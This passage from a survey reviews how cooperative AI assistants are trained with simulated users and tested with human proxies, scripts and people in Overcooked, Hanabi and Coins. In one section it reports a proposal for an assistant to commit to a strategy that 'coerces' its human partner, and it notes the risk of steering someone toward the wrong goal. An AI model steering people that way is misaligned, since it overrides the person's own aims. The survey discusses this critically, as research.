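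Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user to be both realistic and difficult, using human conversations, people's own reports of why they had sent each message, and 13 awkward behaviours, such as gradually changing the requirements and not answering clarifying questions. Assistants trained with this user averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and did better with all nine. Because the new user differed from GPT-5.5 in many ways, the result does not show how much the awkward behaviours contributed. No real people tried these assistants.

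Simulated users also have unintended flaws, which may differ from human ones. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated user lost track of what it had already tried. It completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant restated each attempt. An assistant trained with this user would learn to repeat everything, which might annoy a person with a better memory. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that prompted models often drift from their assigned persona, and uses reinforcement learning to keep them in character.

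Measures of realism can miss serious flaws in simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores were even higher for the users who approved broken work. A designer who chose a training partner by those scores could teach an assistant that broken work is acceptable.

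### When users stop explaining

All these simulated users react to the assistant within a conversation but do not learn over weeks of working with it. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes a hypothetical manager, Alice, who brings an assistant into her team. Despite her corrections, the assistant keeps sending curt messages and assigning work unfairly. Her colleagues stop telling it about their constraints, and it never learns to ask, because people in its training data had no reason to hide such things from a human colleague. Alice eventually gives up on it. Further training to imitate human assistants may not prevent this, since even a small departure from what people expect can change how they behave.

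Çelikok and colleagues propose that designers train assistants to minimize "altruistic regret", the amount by which the partner falls short of what good cooperation would have given them:

Σ (v − partner's payoff in round t)

The value v is the partner's lowest payoff among the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. If v is 0.7 and the partner averages 0.5 over 100 rounds, the regret is 100 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 20.

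The argument assumes that partners learn from experience and can cooperate with one another. If they only learn from experience, they may settle into a poor routine and have no reason to reveal what they want. If they only cooperate with one another, they may punish an outsider's first mistake for the rest of the game, so the assistant would have to imitate them perfectly throughout. When partners do both, the assistant can imitate them briefly and then commit to a fixed strategy, as in the surgeon example.

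The argument so far is mathematical and covers simple repeated games, not conversations. The plan also relies on the assistant sticking to its strategy while the person adapts, and Çelikok and colleagues describe this as trying to "coerce" the partner. The aim is to raise the partner's own payoff, but an assistant that has misjudged what Alice wants would steer her towards the wrong thing just as firmly.

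## How agents are tested with simulated and real people

The choice of partner in a test of a cooperative agent largely determines which weaknesses the test can reveal. Another trained agent takes little effort to use but may behave in the same ways as the agent being tested. A human proxy, which is built from recordings of people, plays more like a person, but only like the people recorded. A script produces one behaviour chosen by the tester. Real people also learn, get bored and take a dislike to the agent, but trials with them are usually too small to reveal rare failures.

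### Agents playing other agents

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, quickly shows whether an agent depends on conventions from its own run. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI, learned agents paired this way scored barely above zero. Such a low score suggests that the agents would also work poorly with people, but Jha and colleagues warn that a high score may mean only that every run found the same convention.

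Language models can also fail this way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game of Hanabi reduced to three colours and three ranks. GPT-5.2 held two 1s, a playable red card and a yellow card that was useless because a yellow 1 was already on the table. Gemini 3 Pro could see both cards. An earlier hint had marked the yellow card as a 1, so Gemini hinted "1" again to point out the red card. GPT-5.2 played the older, yellow card, and the pair lost its only life.

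GPT-5.2's move relied on a rule that many human players follow, which is to give hints only about cards that will be useful later. An experienced player might well have made the same move. The cross-play score counts the failure equally against both models, so it can't show which would be the better partner for such a player.

### Scripts and awkward situations

When an agent does badly with a scripted partner, such as one of Yu and colleagues' tomato cooks, the cause is usually clear. But a scripted partner does only what its designer thought of, and it follows its rule more rigidly than most people would.

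Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a different idea from software engineering, where programmers write "unit tests" that check a program on specific difficult inputs. They placed Overcooked agents in situations where the right response was obvious to a person, and checked whether the agent managed it within a time limit. The tests fell into three groups:

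- Some tested unusual states. For example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent should pick it up and deliver it.
- Others tested the response to a partner's immediate behaviour, such as getting out of the way of a cook who insists on delivering a soup.
- The rest were meant to require memory. If the partner stands still or moves at random, the agent should notice and take over their tasks.

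Small details can change what a learned agent does, so Knott and colleagues varied the starting positions and ran each test 50 times. No trained agent scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the first group of tests, 95% on the second and 75% on the third. The planner had almost no memory, so the third group evidently requires less memory than intended.

Changes in training often affected the test scores and average reward differently. Starting training games from situations in recorded human play raised the test scores, but the agents' average reward with 20 simulated people stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of clones and planners, rather than clones alone, raised average reward but left the test scores about the same. Half of the 20 simulated people were clones and half were planners, which probably explains the higher reward.

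Knott and colleagues had first tried testing with real people, but differences between players hid the differences between agents. Small trials also miss rare problems. If some situation makes an agent fail in one game in 1,000, a trial of 300 games has only a 26% chance of including it, while a product used for a million games will fail about 1,000 times. Unit tests can check such a situation directly if somebody thinks of it, but they don't measure how often it occurs. Knott and colleagues also left out of their tests any situations where several responses were reasonable, which is where many conventions and preferences matter.

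### What a human proxy leaves out

Most papers on Overcooked test agents with behaviour-cloned human proxies, which Yu and colleagues found play in a narrow range of ways. This can change which agent looks best. Suppose 90% of people cook onions and 10% cook tomatoes. One agent scores 200 with both groups, while another scores 205 with onion cooks and 20 with tomato cooks. The second agent scores 5 points more than the first with a proxy that always cooks onions, but with real people it averages 186.5, which is 13.5 points less.

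Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a public test with much stronger proxies. They cloned players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi, then improved the clones by self-play. To keep the improved version close to human play, they minimised

(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × KL(clone ‖ proxy)

where λ sets the weight on staying close to the clone. The self-play step was necessary because the clones became unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Three-player teams of clones scored zero in about 70% of games, while teams of the finished proxies did so in under 0.4%. The two-player proxies still predicted 63% of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points fewer than the clones, and gave hints about as often as people did.

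Researchers can train on 3,079 published games but have no direct access to the proxies, which run on the organisers' server. Each team registers its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games, so it can't keep adjusting an agent until it suits the proxies. These are the scores on the initial leaderboard, out of 25:

| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
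|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

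The two-player winner, off-belief learning, used no human data. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them. At the first level of training, that policy is random, so the agent learns to rely on a hint's literal meaning. At each later level, the agent interprets moves as if the previous level's agent had made them.

The means and medians together reveal how some agents failed. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had a two-player median of zero but a mean of 9.91. At least half its games therefore scored zero, and the others averaged about 20 or more. It often cooperated well but lost everything after three wrong plays. (It played only 100 games, and its results say little about the much stronger language models of late 2026.)

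Playing with these proxies demands a good grasp of conventions but does little to test how an agent copes with mistakes. The recorded players all used a published system of conventions, and the released two-player games average 23.4 points, with none below 13, whereas beginners play very differently. The proxies remember earlier moves, so they can respond to a surprise within a game, but they start every game with the same policy. A person who lost three games because the agent misread a certain hint would probably stop giving it. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing in games with people.

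### The same agent at human speed

When a trial includes people, some of their apparent mistakes may come from the agent's speed. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) measures this effect in Overcooked with 436 people. It compares pairs of people, pairs of agents and mixed pairs, with each person playing 20 episodes. In the first study, a self-play agent acted on every frame of the game. In the second, the same agent paused between actions for as long as people typically did.

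The main measure was

(score of mixed pairs) / (score of human pairs or agent pairs, whichever is higher)

This ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed. The rise of 0.62 is about 71% of the 0.87 shortfall at full speed, but some of it comes from agent pairs, the standard of comparison, doing worse when slowed rather than from mixed pairs doing better. Agent pairs did better than human pairs at full speed but only about as well at human speed. Roessling and colleagues report ratios and not the numbers of soups, so the exact share of the shortfall that was due to speed is unknown. Speed was not the only problem, because mixed pairs still scored below human pairs at human speed (p = .04).

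The way the pairs divided the work also changed. People paired with the fast agent did more than half of each task, whether loading onions, putting soup in dishes or delivering it. The slowed agent loaded more of the onions, while people concentrated on the dishes and deliveries. To explain why the faster agent did less, Roessling and colleagues point out that it had trained only with a partner who acted as often as it did. Compared with that partner, a person acting at normal human speed seems to keep stopping for no reason.

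Slowing the agent at test time makes the trial fairer, but an agent that had practised with slow partners might be able to use its speed to help. In the Hanabi trial with experts, Hu and colleagues also made their agents wait, with longer delays before uncertain moves, partly so that players couldn't tell which partners were AI.

### People change while the score stays flat

In an earlier demonstration with a self-play agent, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tracked how people's behaviour changed over 20 episodes in Cramped Room. The scores of the 18 human pairs rose steadily, while those of the 23 human-agent pairs didn't change significantly. The people paired with the agent gradually took over more of the deliveries, but this didn't raise the score.

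McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent hid any improvement in the person's play because it could do most of the job alone. A proxy with a fixed policy would not have shown the shift. The samples were small, and McDonald and Gonzalez present the results as a demonstration of their software, so the reason for the shift is still unknown. People may enjoy delivering soup, or they may have learned that the agent was better at loading onions.

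### Mistakes that depend on the partner

An agent's choices can also cause human mistakes directly. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the probability that each card people played in Hanabi would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. For example, if a card has eight equally likely possibilities and only three are playable, its probability of failing is 5/8. The convention gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

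Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. They evidently drew on more than the literal content, such as why their partner had chosen that hint at that moment. Pairs of simple rule-based agents had a gap of −0.6 points, mostly because they played cards that were certain to succeed. Success between such agents is therefore poor evidence that either could follow a person's hints. (Learned agents can have a large gap too. It reached 21.7 points for the highest level of off-belief learning.)

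The most useful comparison comes from 2,040 older games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents, assigned at random for each game. Based only on the literal content of the hints, the cards people played were about equally risky with all three agents, with predicted failure rates of 38% to 41%. Yet 34.4% of people's plays failed with the agent that chose hints without considering what the person would infer, compared with 14.4% for one of the agents that did consider this. A designer who modelled human error from games with the first agent would conclude that people misplay about a third of their cards, even though much of that error would disappear with a partner who gave better hints.

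### A good score with a disliked partner

People can score well with a partner and still not want to play with it again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a learned agent and a rule-based one without telling them which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent. An MIT news article about the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, reports that players found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

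In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents. The researchers paid each person $1 per point of their average score, so people had a reason to care about it. Even so, the correlation between the score and people's ratings of the teamwork was only 0.20 with a randomly moving agent excluded, which means the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

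Siu and colleagues also conclude that an agent's scores with other AI agents predict people's ratings of it better than its scores with people do, but this depends on whether the random agent is included. With it, the ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with self-play scores and 0.35 with scores from play with people. Without it, those correlations were 0.17 and 0.20, and scores from cross-play with unrelated agents had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.05). The two agents that did best in that kind of cross-play got low ratings.

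Obvious blunders seem to matter more. Players could press a button to mark a move as questionable. Of the presses that followed a card played by the agent, 43% came after a card that the available information showed would fail. The agents trained by off-belief learning rarely discarded a card that the available information showed was playable, and they received some of the highest ratings. The poor ratings in 2021 therefore do not apply to all learned agents.

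### Warmth and competence

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2024) examined what else people look for in a partner. It used a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours collect coins. Under the standard rules, a player earns 1 point for every coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The game therefore rewards selfishness, unlike Overcooked.

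The researchers trained a selfish agent and one that also valued the other player's reward. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its actions with random ones. Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agents seemed.

In the first study, each extra point of warmth on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23. Warmth predicted people's preferences even after McKee and colleagues controlled for the score. People were slightly less likely to prefer a more competent agent, and they preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one, presumably because the clumsy one took fewer of their coins. One participant wrote of an opponent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character."

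People may not choose the agent they say they prefer. In the third study, 301 people played one round with a single agent, then decided whether to play the next with it or alone. Warmth again about doubled the odds of choosing the agent, while competence made no significant difference. A dislike of competence may not carry over to a common-payoff game, where a skilful partner can't profit at the person's expense. But an agent that keeps taking the onion someone was reaching for could still seem cold, even if this raises the team's score.

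The score is an even poorer measure when the person wants something other than a high score. Suppose a person who only wants tomato soup works with two agents. With the first, the team delivers 8 tomato soups. With the second, it delivers 12 onion soups because the agent keeps spoiling the tomato ones. At 20 points per soup, the team scores 160 with the first agent and 240 with the second, although the second gave the person nothing they wanted. Instructions can hide this problem too. Yu and colleagues note that people told to score as high as possible may simply go along with the agent's strategy.

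### Who plays, for how long and where

Practice can change how an agent compares with a human partner. In the CoGrid study, human pairs kept improving while human-agent pairs did not, so the agent would compare better in a one-game trial than in a 20-game trial. Siu and colleagues left the first of every four games out of their 2025 analysis, which reduces the effect of unfamiliarity but also discards the only game in which the partners had not played together before.

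If everyone plays with every agent, differences in skill between people matter less, but people play better with the later agents because of practice or worse because of boredom. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study that addressed this by having its 94 participants play two rounds each with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned one, in one of four orders. In their third study, McKee and colleagues instead gave each person only one agent, which avoids order effects but needs more participants.

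Excluding participants, or losing them partway through, can also bias results. Roessling and colleagues excluded people who missed episodes or did none of the cooking. This removed 10% and 22% of participants in the two studies of mixed pairs, but 45% of those recruited for human pairs. Some of the difference arises because one unsuitable person rules out a whole human pair, so if one person in five is unsuitable, 36% of pairs contain at least one. But if some people left because the game was going badly, the remaining pairs make strangers look better at cooperating than they are. Online Hanabi records have a similar bias because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes, players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

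A few frequent players can also dominate the data. In the older Hanabi games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. Counting every participant equally reduced the convention gap from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

The choice of kitchens can change which agent ranks first. Averaged over the five kitchens in Yu and colleagues' trial with people, the hidden-utility agent came first of four, with about 275 points against 260 for the runner-up. If they had used only Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Distant Tomato, it would have come third, with 278 against 283 for fictitious co-play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) had 119 people try three agents each, but assigned each person to one of three layouts. This design makes the comparison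 between agents more precise, but a difference between layouts could partly reflect who played in each.
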